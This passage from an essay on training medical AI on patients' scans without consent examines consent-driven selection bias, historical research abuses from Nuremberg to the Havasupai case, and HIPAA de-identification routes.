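Consent was not among these obstacles, because Nightingale doesn't ask patients for it. A waiver of consent from every ethics board in the country would not remove the export fees, restore the deleted files or make the lawyers less cautious.

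### The Canadian stroke registry

Obermeyer told Tech Brew that Nightingale's work "would be impossible" if it had to ask each of its hundreds of thousands of patients for consent. The number of patients alone doesn't explain this, since UK Biobank, which follows about half a million British volunteers for research, posted invitations to 9.2 million people. A more serious problem is that patients who agree may differ from the rest, especially in their risk of death.

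The best-known evidence of how asking for consent affects data comes from *Impracticability of Informed Consent in the Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network* (Tu, Willison and colleagues, 2004). Research nurses asked stroke patients, or relatives of those who could not answer, for permission to add their records to a national registry. They enrolled 39% of 4,285 eligible patients in the first phase and 51% of 2,823 in the second. Among enrolled patients, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those who were not enrolled. A model trained on the registry would therefore have badly underestimated the risk of dying in hospital after a stroke.

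Most of the missing patients had not refused. *Variation in recruitment across sites in a consent-based clinical data registry* (Willison, Kapral and colleagues, 2006) reports what happened to every 100 eligible patients in the second phase. The nurses never approached 30, often because the patient had died, had gone home or could not be reached after several attempts. Of the 70 they approached, about 12 refused, 8 could not communicate well enough or did not share a language with the nurses, and 50 enrolled.

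Better organisation would have brought in more people, which weakens the claim that consent was impracticable. At the five hospitals where the emergency department helped, for example by telling the nurses about new patients, the nurses approached 80.5% of patients, compared with 67% elsewhere. Refusal rates ranged from 5% at one hospital to 75% at another, which suggests that a lot depended on how the nurses asked. But even with better organisation, they could not have asked a patient who died within an hour of arriving. According to Sunnybrook, the Toronto hospital where Tu worked, Tu concluded that asking everybody was desirable but often not practical. Ontario later allowed the registry to receive records without consent.

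### How the way of asking changes the answer

The 84% average agreement rate under opt-in, from the review by de Man and colleagues, seems to contradict the Canadian result, but it is a poor guide to how patients would respond to a letter about an old X-ray. Rates in individual studies ranged from 19% to 99%, and three of the 13 studies behind the average supplied more than four fifths of the people. The largest study asked American parents for access to their children's vaccination records at the end of a phone interview about vaccines. Parents who had just answered questions about vaccines were unusually likely to agree.

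Consent rates varied widely with the method of asking. On average, 90% of people agreed when the request was part of registration or the start of treatment, 86% when someone asked them in conversation, and 57% when the request came by post. Postal studies averaged 76% with reminders and 53% without. People were also somewhat more willing to consent to future research in general (90%) than to a single study (79%). These figures come from different studies of different patients, so the method of asking may not account for the whole gap.

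The one study that compared opt-in with opt-out was a randomised experiment in which researchers asked Australian mothers about linking their babies' vaccination and hospital records. Under opt-in, 120 of 564 mothers agreed and the rest didn't reply. Under opt-out, 25 of 565 objected. If the two groups were alike, about three quarters of the mothers would have done nothing under either rule, so the default determined whether their babies' records could be linked. Neither result shows how many mothers would have agreed if they had had to choose.

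Even when most patients consent, the data can leave out many of the sickest. A breast cancer registry in New Zealand got consent from about 90% of women with invasive cancer. The cancer had spread to other parts of the body in 13% of the women without consent on record, compared with 3% of those who consented. By these figures, the 10% without recorded consent had about a third of the cancers that had spread. Some of these women may never have received a form, so their absence may again be partly due to a failure to ask.

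The two opt-out studies in the review lost only 3% to 4% of people. One found no significant difference in health between those who objected and the rest, and the other found none in income or education. Opt-out therefore largely solves the statistical problem, at least where few people object, but it leaves open the moral question of whether it respects patients who never opened the letter.

### A worked example

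Suppose a hospital has scans of 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 die within ten years. It asks for consent soon after each scan, and 60% of those who will survive the ten years agree, but only 20% of those who will die. The training set then has 5,400 survivors and 200 patients who died, so the proportion who died is 3.6%, compared with 10% of all the patients scanned.

These rates are realistic for very ill patients. If half of the Canadian stroke patients enrolled, the registry's death rates imply that it included just over half of those who survived their hospital stay, but only about a quarter of those who died.

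For patients whose scans look alike, the effect on the model follows a simple rule:

odds of death in the data = true odds × (consent rate of those who die ÷ consent rate of survivors)

The odds of death are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. In this example, the consent rates are 20% for patients who died and 60% for those who survived. If these rates are the same for every kind of scan, the predicted odds are a third of the true odds. A patient with a true risk of 50% gets a prediction of 25%, and one with a true risk of 10% gets 3.6%. The predictions are badly calibrated, but they rank patients in the same order as before, so the AUC is unaffected.

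Researchers can correct the predicted odds by multiplying them by three. To calculate this factor, they need only the total numbers of deaths and survivors among the hospital's patients, not the scans of people who didn't agree. The lost precision is harder to recover. With 200 deaths instead of 1,000, the standard error of a hazard ratio is more than twice as large, and the hospital would have to ask five times as many patients to make up for it.

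The simple correction fails when the gap in consent depends on what the scan shows. Suppose 2,000 of the patients have a sign of a disease that can kill within days. Most of those it kills die before anyone asks them, so only 5% of them consent. Among patients who die without the sign, 30% consent. The totals are the same as before:

| | Patients with the sign | Patients without the sign |
|---|---|---|
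| All patients | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Deaths | 400 | 600 |
| True risk of death | 20% | 7.5% |
| Patients who die and had consented | 20 | 180 |
| Survivors who consent | 960 | 4,440 |
| Risk of death in the consented data | 2.0% | 3.9% |

The sign nearly triples the risk of death, but a model trained on these data would learn that the sign halves the risk. Tripling the odds gives 5.9% with the sign and 10.8% without it, so the sign would still appear to lower the risk. It would look protective for much the same reason that asthma did in the pneumonia project, except that the cause here is missing patients rather than good treatment.

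Whether a patient can consent may depend on what the scan shows. *Selection bias in clinical stroke trials depending on ability to consent* reports that the location of the brain damage strongly predicted whether a patient could give consent, probably because some strokes cause unconsciousness or loss of language. Patients who could not consent also died more often. Leaving them out distorts the model when, among patients with the same damage, those who die are especially likely to be missing. The higher death rate alone does not cause this, because if patients with damage in a certain place consent less often whether or not they go on to die, the model has fewer of their scans but still learns the right risk from them.

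The example also assumes that the hospital asks for consent early. If it wrote today to everyone who had an X-ray in 2010, the dead could not reply, and a strict opt-in rule would leave no deaths in the data. American research rules define a human subject as a living individual, so researchers might ask only the survivors and use the scans of the dead without consent. That would reverse the bias, because with 1,000 deaths and 5,400 survivors, deaths would make up 15.6% of the data instead of 10%.

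### Evidence from UK Biobank

UK Biobank is a common example of how unrepresentative volunteers can be. Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants*, report that 5.45% of the people invited took part. The rate was 8.3% in the least deprived areas and 3.1% in the most deprived. At ages 70 to 74, the death rate was 46% lower for male participants and 56% lower for female participants than in the general population.

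UK Biobank shows how healthy a group of volunteers can be. Its low response rate does not predict how many patients would let researchers use a scan they have already had, because UK Biobank asked people to travel to an assessment centre, answer long questionnaires and give biological samples.

The links between risk factors and death can still be accurate when a study's participants have a low death rate. *Comparison of risk factor associations in UK Biobank against representative, general population based studies* tested this by comparing UK Biobank with national health surveys that had an average response rate of 68%, covered the same age range and used the same death registers. UK Biobank's participants died less often, but known risk factors had similar associations with death in both groups. In the terms of the worked example, volunteering had mostly caused the kind of error that researchers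 can correct.

This is good evidence that consented data can be useful. But the comparison tested established risk factors in people who were mostly well enough to visit an assessment centre. A network is trained to find patterns that nobody has identified, and many hospital patients are far sicker, so the Canadian registry may be a better guide to how consent would affect a hospital's archive.

Researchers can also give more weight to the kinds of people who are under-represented. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* describes weights based on census data. These weights lowered the participants' average age from 59.5 to 56.2, close to the 55.9 of the population UK Biobank had tried to recruit, and moved average health and education towards the census figures.

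Weights of this kind depend on facts that researchers have about everyone, such as age and education. In the table above, each of the 20 consenting patients who had the sign and died would have to represent 20 people. To find that number, somebody would have to look for the sign in the scans of people who had not consented, and the estimate would still rest on 20 deaths.

### Data from people who agreed

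Some researchers have obtained usable data by asking, which is the strongest evidence against the third premise, that they can't. Everyone whose X-ray went into CXR-risk had given written consent to take part in a screening trial. The trial data were in several ways better than a hospital archive, with long follow-up and standard X-rays. The participants had not specifically agreed to have their scans train a mortality model, which in most cases nobody had yet thought of, but they knew they were in a study and that researchers would follow their health.

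Trial data take years to collect and cover a narrow group of people. PLCO began enrolling people in 1993, and CXR-risk was published in 2019. A model for ordinary hospital use would also have to work on a 30-year-old with chest pain and a woman on a ventilator, and neither could have joined a trial of symptom-free people aged 55 to 74.

A hospital biobank, which stores patients' samples and health records for research, comes closer to ordinary care. Penn Medicine trained Percival on CT scans from its biobank. Earlier genetic studies that used this biobank describe its participants as having consented to research on their samples and records. Penn Medicine's announcement gives no details of the consent, so it is unclear whether all 50,000 patients agreed, and to what. Without those details, Percival can't serve as proof that asking for consent works.

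Percival's data also came from a single health system, and its patients had an average of eight CT scans each, so many were probably seriously ill. *Generalizable CT Vision-Language Modeling for Population Health and Disease Risk*, the paper on the model, describes training it by matching each scan with its radiologist's report. The 400,000 scans therefore show that a biobank can supply images on a large scale, but not that it can supply enough records of deaths to train a model on outcomes.

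For future scans, the third premise looks weak. One American hospital in the review by de Man and colleagues added a research consent form to its registration paperwork, and 92% of 15,789 patients agreed. A hospital could do the same for everyone who comes for a scan, send reminders, ask relatives when a patient can't answer, and count the deaths among those who refuse to correct the model's calibration. It would still miss some emergency patients and have to wait until the end of 2036 for its first full set of ten-year outcomes. The premise is much stronger for scans hospitals already hold, because many of the patients whose outcomes are most useful for training the model are dead.

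## The research abuses behind today's consent rules

The rules that might stop a hospital from using the man's X-ray grew out of cases in which researchers injured people, lied to them, or chose them because they could not refuse. Opponents of research without consent often cite these cases, and supporters often reply that analysing an old X-ray is nothing like them. Knowing exactly what was wrong in each case helps in judging between the two sides, because researchers could repeat only some of these wrongs with an archive of scans.

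### The Nazi experiments and the Nuremberg Code

From the mid-1930s, German doctors did research on prisoners and psychiatric patients who could not refuse. At the Dachau concentration camp, they exposed men to freezing cold and low air pressure, sometimes until the men died, and infected more than a thousand people with malaria to test drugs. *The victims of unethical human experiments and coerced research under National Socialism* (Weindling, von Villiez and colleagues, 2016) documents 15,754 confirmed victims of such research and another 12,005 people whose claims could not yet be verified. About a quarter of the confirmed victims died. Most of those who died were people, such as murdered psychiatric patients, whose bodies researchers then used. Many survivors were severely disabled for life.

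In December 1946 an American tribunal in Nuremberg put 23 people on trial, 20 of them doctors. It convicted 16 and sentenced seven to death. *Fifty Years Later* (Shuster, 1997) describes how the defence lawyers argued that American researchers had also done dangerous experiments on prisoners, including infecting them with malaria. Andrew Ivy, an American physiologist who testified for the prosecution, replied that the American prisoners had volunteered. But he had to admit that the United States had no written principles for such research until December 1946, when the American Medical Association adopted some for the trial.

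The judges responded with ten conditions for experiments on people, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first, as quoted on the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's page *The Nuremberg Code*, is that "the voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential". The ninth gives subjects the right to end the experiment. The other eight are about good design and physical danger. For example, researchers must test on animals first and stop if they think the subject is likely to be injured or die. None of the ten mentions medical records or stored tissue.

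According to Shuster, no country had adopted the whole Nuremberg Code as law by 1997, but its consent requirement had become part of international human-rights law.

### The Tuskegee syphilis study

The Tuskegee study looks more like the proposal than any other abuse of living patients, because its doctors also followed people until they died to learn what a disease had done to them. In 1932, the US Public Health Service began observing Black men with untreated syphilis in Macon County, Alabama. CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline* lists 399 men with the disease and 201 without it, while Reverby (2022), in *An Opportunity of This Kind*, counts 427 and 197. The men with syphilis were already in its late, symptomless stage when the researchers recruited them. CDC's *About The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee* states that the researchers did not infect them.

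Nobody told the men they were in an experiment. *Racism and Research* (Brandt, 1978) shows from officials' letters that doctors told them they had "bad blood", a local name for syphilis and other ailments, and promised free care. Most of the men with syphilis received a mercury ointment that did not work. When the doctors wanted to do spinal taps, which are painful and served only for diagnosis here, they sent the men a letter describing the procedure as their "last chance for special free treatment".

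The Public Health Service had planned to stop the study after six months. In 1933 it decided to continue until the men died, because its doctors thought that only autopsies could confirm the damage. One doctor, Oliver Wenger, wrote that "we have no further interest in these patients until they die". Alabama law required a relative's signature for an autopsy, but nothing required the men's consent to the study. To get the signatures, the Public Health Service arranged for a charity, the Milbank Memorial Fund, to pay about $50 towards each burial. Reverby reports that, by 1971, 428 of the men had died and doctors had done 234 autopsies.

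The doctors also tried to stop the men from getting treatment. In 1934 they gave local physicians a list of the men and asked the physicians not to treat anyone on it. During the Second World War, when the army ordered some of the men to start treatment, officials gave the draft board a list of 256 men to exclude from treatment, and the board agreed. The treatments available in 1932 were toxic but useful. A government panel later cited figures from that year showing that 85% of treated patients with late, symptomless syphilis did well, compared with 35% of untreated ones. Penicillin was the treatment of choice by 1943, yet by 1952 only 7.5% of the men had received what doctors would consider an adequate dose.

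In 1969 a committee of experts met for about three hours and recommended that the Tuskegee syphilis study continue. The study ended in 1972, after the Associated Press reported on it. By then at least 28 of the men in the study had died directly of syphilis, and the true number may have exceeded 100. The government settled a lawsuit for $10 million in 1974, and President Clinton apologised in 1997.

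The Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel's *Report on Charge I* (1973) concluded that the study was unethical from the start, because nobody should face an avoidable risk of death or injury without freely agreeing to it. Brandt thought this much too mild, because the panel wrote as if the men had volunteered without enough information, when officials had lied to them about the study.

An earlier study in Oslo helps to distinguish the follow-up from the wrongs. Between 1890 and 1910, the head of a clinic there withheld mercury from almost 2,000 patients with syphilis because he was convinced it did no good. In the 1920s, his successor found out what had happened to 473 of them. About 28% had recovered on their own, but 14% had disease of the heart or blood vessels. Whether or not withholding mercury was right, the successor played no part in that decision and learned the course of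 the disease by looking back. Researchers who train models on outcomes also look back, since the man with the cough had already died by the time they might first have looked at his X-ray.

The Tuskegee doctors were waiting for outcomes that had not yet happened, and treatment would have spoiled their data, so they had a reason to keep the men ill. The official who proposed the study called the untreated men a "ready-made situation", and his colleagues described their work as observing nature. Brandt points out that they did more than observe, since they handed out fake medicine and warned other doctors not to treat the men. Supporters of research on scans also say that the data already exist, which is true of a patient who died in 2019 but less clearly true of one the hospital is still treating.

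### Cancer cells, hepatitis and Beecher's list

In a 1963 study run by Chester Southam and Emanuel Mandel at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in New York, doctors injected live cancer cells into frail, chronically ill patients to learn how the body rejects foreign tissue. The patients were told it was a skin test, according to a history of research ethics from Missouri Western State University. *The weight of harm* lists two mainstream funders for the study, the Public Health Service and the American Cancer Society.

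Southam expected the patients to reject the cells, and they did. The main wrong was therefore deception, which makes the case more relevant to scans than one in which people died. New York's Board of Regents, which oversaw medical licences, put both doctors on probation for a year. In 1966 the Public Health Service began to fund studies only after a committee at the researcher's own institution had reviewed them, but it continued its own study in Tuskegee until 1972.

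At Willowbrook State School, a New York institution for children with mental disabilities, the doctor Saul Krugman studied hepatitis from the 1950s. *Back to WHAT?* describes how his team fed almost 100 uninfected children a preparation of virus from other children's stool. Parents had signed consent forms, but the institution may have admitted some children only if their parents agreed, which would have left those parents little choice. Krugman argued until the end of his life that the children would have caught hepatitis at Willowbrook anyway, much as the Tuskegee doctors argued that their patients would never have been treated.

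Researchers were also wrong about the danger. In *Dangerous Medicine*, a review of a history of the American hepatitis experiments, Cohen (2023) notes that for most of the period nobody had identified the separate hepatitis viruses. The researchers were giving people a mixture of these viruses, two of which can cause lifelong infection. In 1983, the US government added special protections for children in research.

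Both studies were among 22 that Henry Beecher, a Harvard professor of anaesthesia, described in a 1966 article in *The New England Journal of Medicine*. In others, researchers withheld effective treatment from people with typhoid and rheumatic fever, according to Harvard Magazine's *Brief life of Henry Knowles Beecher, anesthetist and late-blooming ethicist* (2017). The work came from leading institutions, and Beecher said such research was common. According to *Public Health Classics*, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* had rejected an earlier version of the article, and colleagues accused him of exaggerating. The article made it much harder to believe that only Nazis needed a code of research ethics.

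### Helsinki, the National Research Act and Belmont

The World Medical Association, which represents national associations of doctors, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964. The first version covered research on patients and volunteers. Since 2000 the Declaration has also covered research on identifiable data, so unlike the Nuremberg Code, it applies directly to research using X-rays that carry patients' names.

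Under the current Declaration of Helsinki, from 2024, researchers must get consent to store such data and for any reuse they can foresee. If consent is impossible or impracticable to obtain, an ethics committee may approve research on stored data without it. Between 2008 and 2013, a committee could also do so if asking for consent would threaten the validity of the research, for example because the sickest patients would be missing from the data. The World Medical Association then removed that ground, so a researcher who relies on the Declaration today cannot cite this consent bias alone and must show that getting consent is impossible or impracticable.

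In the United States, the outcry over Tuskegee led to the National Research Act of July 1974. It required ethics boards to review federally funded research on people, and it set up a commission to identify the principles behind the rules. The commission published its answer, the Belmont Report, in 1979. HHS's *Read the Belmont Report* gives the full text, which rests on three principles:

- **Respect for persons** means letting people make their own decisions and protecting those who can't. In practice, researchers must get informed consent.
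- **Beneficence** means avoiding harm and doing as much good as possible. Researchers and ethics boards must compare the risks with the benefits.
- **Justice** means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly. Researchers may not pick people just because they are poor, ill or easy to reach.

These principles don't give a clear answer about old scans. Respect for persons is a reason to ask patients for consent, but beneficence may be a reason not to, if asking produces a model that underestimates the sickest patients' risk. The commission did not rank the principles and accepted that they would conflict in hard cases.

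The Belmont Report tells researchers to distinguish cases in which telling subjects the truth would ruin the research from cases in which it would merely be inconvenient. That passage is about studies that withhold some facts from people who have agreed to take part, but the same test works for consent. Asking is impossible if the patient died years ago, but only inconvenient and expensive if the patient is having a scan this afternoon.

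### Cells, organs and blood

In each of the abuses described so far, doctors did something to a living patient. The next four cases were mainly disputes over material that doctors had already taken, so they are closer to the use of archived scans.

In 1951 Henrietta Lacks, a Black mother of five, went to Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore with cervical cancer. Before treating her, a surgeon took a sample of the tumour for research without asking, which was normal at the time. Lacks died later that year. Her cells were the first human cells that scientists could keep growing indefinitely. Companies sold them, and laboratories around the world used them, including to help develop the polio vaccine. Her family found out only in the 1970s, when researchers wanted blood samples from them. A book later printed details from her medical records, and in 2013 scientists published the cells' genome,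 which contains clues about her descendants' genes.

No law followed directly from the case. In 2013 the US National Institutes of Health agreed with the family that researchers would have to apply for access to the genome and that relatives would help review the applications. In 2023 Lacks's estate settled a lawsuit against Thermo Fisher Scientific, which had sold products made from the cells. Taking the sample probably made no difference to Lacks's health. The family complained about secrecy, lost privacy and the money others had made.

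The courts did rule on John Moore's case. Doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles removed his spleen in 1976 to treat leukaemia. For seven years afterwards, his doctor, David Golde, had him travel from Seattle to give blood and other samples. Moore said he had believed the visits were for his health. Golde was using the samples to develop a cell line, which the university patented and in which Golde had a financial stake.

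In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court considered whether Moore would have a case if all this was true. It decided that he could not sue as the owner of the cells, and so had no right to a share of the money, partly because it feared that ownership claims would hold up research. But he could sue because his doctor had not told him about the research or the money. Under the ruling, doctors who ask a patient to agree to a procedure must disclose any personal interest, financial or scientific, that might affect their judgement.

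At Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool, the pathologist Dick van Velzen kept the organs of nearly every child on whom he did a post-mortem between 1988 and 1995. He kept them for research, but most went unused. The official Redfern inquiry reported in 2001 that the hospital had more than 2,000 containers of body parts from about 850 infants. Many parents had agreed to a post-mortem, or to the hospital keeping "tissue", and thought this meant small samples. Some held a second or third funeral as the hospital returned more organs.

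The children were dead and could not suffer, and nobody had revealed their names. Their parents were still deeply distressed, and few people would say they had no reason to be. This is a problem for the view that research on the dead can't wrong anybody.

Parliament responded with the Human Tissue Act 2004, which made it a crime in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to keep or use tissue from the dead for research without consent. Researchers may still use tissue left over from a living patient's care without consent if an ethics committee approves and the researchers can't tell whose it is. The Act doesn't apply to images. There was a reason to treat organs and images differently, because organs matter to grieving families in a way that X-rays usually don't. But as a result, the main British law to come out of the scandal doesn't protect patients whose scans are used in research.

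The Havasupai, a small Native American tribe who live in the Grand Canyon, had high rates of diabetes. In the early 1990s, researchers from Arizona State University took blood from members of the tribe, who understood that the research was about diabetes. Around 100 of them signed a form that allowed studies of "behavioral/medical disorders". Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migration from Asia. The migration research contradicted the tribe's belief that its people originated in the canyon. One member learned of the other studies in 2003, when she attended a student's presentation at the university.

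The tribe sued. The researchers said the consent form covered their work, and no court ruled on whether it did. In 2010 the university paid $700,000 to 41 members and returned the remaining blood. The case led to no new national law, though many ethics boards now treat it as a warning about vague consent forms. Removing the donors' names would not have helped, because the findings that upset people were about the tribe as a whole.

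### Patients chosen for death from forms

One of the worst cases of medical information being used to harm patients was disguised as research. In the autumn of 1939, Nazi officials sent questionnaires to German hospitals, asylums and nursing homes. Staff had to report patients with conditions such as schizophrenia, epilepsy and dementia, anyone who had been there for more than five years, and anyone who was not "of German or related blood". The form and its covering letter gave the impression of a statistical survey, as the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Euthanasia Program and Aktion T4* explains, but the form put unusual emphasis on whether the patient could work.

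Officials sent copies of each patient's registration form to three doctors, who marked it with a red plus if they thought the patient should die and a blue minus if they thought the patient should live. T4-Denkmal's *The registration form procedure* puts the number of assessing doctors at 40 and the number of patients on file at more than 200,000. By its own count, the programme had gassed 70,273 people by August 1941. The killing then continued by injection, overdose and starvation, and historians estimate a total of 250,000 deaths.

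A separate committee dealt with children. According to Facing History's *Unworthy to Live* (2023), it claimed to be collecting information "to clarify certain scientific questions", and its members never examined a child or spoke to a family.

Many of the people who filled in the patient forms for the Nazi "euthanasia" programme did not know what the forms were for. Lifton's *The Nazi Doctors* describes doctors who suspected that the government wanted to put their patients to work, and who exaggerated the patients' illnesses to protect them. This would have made a red plus, the mark for death, more likely.

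Researchers also took part. The neuropathologist Julius Hallervorden examined about 700 brains of murdered patients, according to *Historical review*, and German institutes kept victims' body parts for decades. Weindling and colleagues also count at least 21,498 Roma and Sinti whom racial scientists studied for their ancestry and physical features. The police used the scientists' classifications to decide whom to deport to the camps. This is the clearest example of research data being used against the people studied.

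The Nuremberg judges convicted some of those who ran the killing programme, but the Code they wrote covers experiments and does not prohibit doctors from handing over patients' files.

### Which of these wrongs can happen to a stored scan

The cases involve at least seven wrongs. They depend on different facts, so a stored scan can rule out one and leave another.

| Wrong | Clear example | Can it happen when researchers analyse a stored scan? |
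|---|---|---|
| Bodily harm | Dachau | No. The scan is over, and the patient had it for care |
| Deception | Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital | Yes, if the hospital hides the research or misleads patients about it |
| Treatment withheld | Tuskegee | Not if the patient has died. Possibly if the patient is alive |
| Exploitation of the powerless | Willowbrook | Yes, if some groups supply the data and others get the benefit |
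| Use beyond what people agreed to | Havasupai | Yes, in nearly every case |
| Profit without sharing | Moore | Yes, if a company sells the model |
| Records turned against their subjects | The Nazi killing programme | Yes, if someone can identify the patients or uses the model against them |

Bodily harm is the easiest harm to rule out. Analysing the man's X-ray in 2026 cannot physically hurt him because he is dead, and analysing a living patient's existing scan exposes them to no extra radiation. A bad model could hurt people later by prompting needless surgery or false reassurance, but most of them would be future patients, and asking the people in the training set for consent would not protect those future patients.

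Testing a diagnostic model can involve withholding treatment, as the Tuskegee study did. Before a hospital lets doctors see a new model's predictions, the developers may run it silently on current patients and wait to see whether the predictions come true. If the model marks a lung tumour that the radiologist missed, and the team says nothing because the test isn't finished, the patient is in a position uncomfortably like that of the men in Tuskegee. The case is different if the model predicts only that a patient will die, because nobody yet knows whether acting on such a prediction from a scan would help. That uncertainty also made it acceptable for the Taiwanese ECG trial to withhold alerts from its control group, but it could not excuse the Tuskegee doctors once penicillin was available.

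A team can avoid the problem by deciding in advance which findings it must report to a patient's doctor. Someone must then be able to identify the patient, which de-identification makes harder. A hospital that wants to protect patients' privacy and still be able to warn them therefore needs to keep the key linking scans to patients somewhere safe.

Whether using the scans is exploitative depends on which hospitals supply them and who can afford the resulting model. A complete archive includes both rich and poor patients, so using it doesn't single anyone out as the Willowbrook and Tuskegee studies did. A company that trained its model on public hospitals' records and sold it only to expensive private hospitals would commit the kind of injustice the Belmont commission had in mind. Leaving out disadvantaged patients is no solution, because a model trained without them may not work well enough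 to help them. The knee-pain network worked less well when its training data included no Black patients.

Some projects will probably profit from patients' scans without sharing the money with them, since companies already charge for access to hospital data. This is more or less serious depending on how much each person contributed. One X-ray among 85,000 is worth almost nothing alone, unlike Moore's cells, which were valuable by themselves. It would make more sense to give a fair return to patients as a group, for example by letting the hospitals that supplied the scans use the model cheaply.

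Training a model on old scans almost unavoidably uses them in ways the patients didn't agree to. The Havasupai at least knew they were giving blood for research, but the man had an X-ray because of a cough. If he thought about the image at all, he probably expected it to help his doctor and then sit in a file.

Records can be used against patients in two ways. Someone might trace a scan back to a named person, though strong security makes this less likely. An insurer or government might also apply the finished model to people's new scans and treat them worse because of the result. The second can happen even if nobody identifies a patient in the training data, and it affects patients who refused to take part as much as those who agreed.

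### Whether the history condemns research on records

The case for applying this history to scans rests on people who were wronged without being injured. The New York hospital patients' bodies rejected the cancer cells. Losing a piece of her tumour did not injure Lacks. The Havasupai lost only a little blood, which they had agreed to give. Most people think these cases were abuses, yet they would hardly count as abuses if only harm mattered. So a small risk to patients is not enough to justify using their scans without consent.

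Supporters of research on records say that the scans already exist and that patients will never notice. Researchers have given the same excuses before. In Tuskegee, they said that the situation already existed and that they were only watching. At Willowbrook, Krugman said that the children would have been infected anyway. These earlier excuses came from respected scientists who seem to have believed them, and other doctors mostly went along. The Public Health Service reported on Tuskegee in medical journals for decades with little protest, and the committee that reviewed the study in 1969 was made up almost entirely of medical experts. On this view, consent matters because researchers are poor judges of their own projects and only the patient is certain to look out for the patient's interests.

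*The Nuremberg Code and the Nuremberg Trial* (1996) argues that the Nuremberg judges intended their Code to apply to ordinary medical research as well as Nazi crimes. Read literally, the Code's first sentence makes no exception for research that is harmless or useful.

One argument against applying this history to stored scans is that the Nuremberg Code was written to govern experiments performed on people. Its rules about animal tests and the right to stop an experiment make little sense for an X-ray taken nine years ago, and the judges gave no sign that they had medical records in mind. The Tuskegee panel likewise tied its consent rule to the risk of death or physical harm. If the Public Health Service had honestly offered the men the best treatment available and later used death certificates, without their consent, to see how long they lived, hardly anyone would now remember the study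 as an atrocity.

The Nazi killing programme is also weak evidence for a consent rule in research. The state ordered hospitals to fill in the forms, and a government willing to murder patients would not have sought an ethics board's approval. Stronger limits on who can demand medical records, and for what purpose, would be more relevant, but they too work only while the government obeys the law. The programme is still a good reason to worry about large collections of identifiable records, no matter who assembled them or how good their intentions were.

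Linked records have also helped the victims of abuse. Weindling and colleagues linked camp documents, compensation claims and court files to identify the victims of Nazi research, many of whom were dead and could not have consented. The archives had granted access on condition that the team protect individuals' identities, so it published its results for groups. The findings corrected the belief that only a few hundred people had survived the experiments, a belief that had shaped the first compensation scheme in 1951.

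The second argument is right about the experiments on living people. Invoking Dachau or Tuskegee against the analysis of old X-rays is misleading, unless the point is about secrecy or about researchers judging their own work. Both are real dangers in research on records. Telling the public about the research and letting outsiders review it would reduce them, even without asking each patient for consent.

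The tissue cases are harder for supporters to answer. At Alder Hey, parents would probably have objected even if the hospital had announced its policy on a poster, because they cared about what happened to their children's bodies. The Havasupai cared about the questions scientists were asking. Supporters can reply that a scan doesn't carry the meaning that a child's heart does, and that a prediction of death doesn't challenge anyone's religion. This is probably true for most patients. But whether a use offends patients depends on their values, which a hospital can only guess at if it doesn't ask them.

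## When the law allows research on scans without consent

Suppose a hospital wants to link 500,000 chest X-rays to a death register and train a model on the result. Staff would use patients' names and birth dates to find them in the register, then remove the identifiers before giving the file to the people training the model. In the United States, the European Union, England and Taiwan, a hospital could probably do this lawfully without asking each patient, but the conditions and the patient's power to refuse vary a great deal.

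### The American privacy rule

The main American privacy rule for hospitals comes from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updated Common Rule*, a hospital needs a patient's authorization to use their health information for research, unless an ethics board or a similar privacy board waives the requirement. The hospital also doesn't need authorization if it removes enough identifying information from the file.

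| Route | Exact date of death in the file? | What the hospital must do |
|---|---|---|
| De-identified data, "safe harbor" method | No | Remove 18 types of identifier |
| De-identified data, expert method | Only if the risk of identification stays very small | Have an expert assess and document the risk |
| Limited data set | Yes | Remove names and other direct identifiers, and sign an agreement with the recipient |
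| Waiver of authorization | Yes | Satisfy a board that the project meets set criteria |

A limited data set suits this kind of training well. According to the government's explanation, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, it could include dates of admission and service, the date of death and a five-digit ZIP code. In return, the recipient must promise not to identify or contact the patients.

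None of the first three routes covers matching scans to outcomes, because matching needs names or other identifiers. A hospital that sends names to an outside register for research will usually need a waiver to do so, even if the people training the model never see the names.

### Why the date of death becomes an interval or a year

The safe harbor method is the simplest route, but it removes part of the label because it allows only the year of any date. HHS's guidance specifically lists the date of death, and the date of the X-ray must also be reduced to the year.

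Suppose the man had his X-ray in 2010 and died in 2019. From the years alone, the developers would know only that he lived for between eight and ten years afterwards. If another patient had an X-ray in 2010 and died in 2020, the gap could be between nine and eleven years, so the developers couldn't tell whether that patient had died within ten years.

The hospital can solve this by working out the label before it deletes the dates. The man's entry could read "died within ten years" or "died in the tenth year after the X-ray". The second label is exact enough for training a survival model in yearly steps.

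It is less clear whether the hospital could give the interval between scan and death in days. According to a clarification in Bricker Graydon's text, safe harbor allows a person's age in months, days or even hours, which suggests that a length of time is not a date. But HHS's guidance does not expressly approve such intervals. Anyone who learned the date of the X-ray from another source could add the interval to get the exact date of death, and HHS lists death registries among the public sources that can be used to identify the person in a record. A cautious hospital would round to whole years or pay for an expert's opinion.

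Safe harbor also removes information that developers need to check the model. It puts patients over 89 into a single group of "90 or older", although their risk of death rises steeply with each year. It removes the dates of later treatment, so the hospital has to turn those into intervals as well before anyone can check whether good care made a dangerous illness look safe. Device serial numbers have to go too, but the hospital should at least keep each scanner's make and model, or nobody will be able to test whether the network has learned to recognise the machine.

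An expert can allow more detail. HHS sets no numerical limit for a "very small" risk, and the expert may consider who will receive the data and what other records they could get. Some experts certify a file only for a limited time, because computers improve and new data become public.

With either method of de-identification, the hospital may give each patient a random code and keep the key. It would need the key to warn a living patient about an urgent finding.

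### Applying the conditions for a waiver

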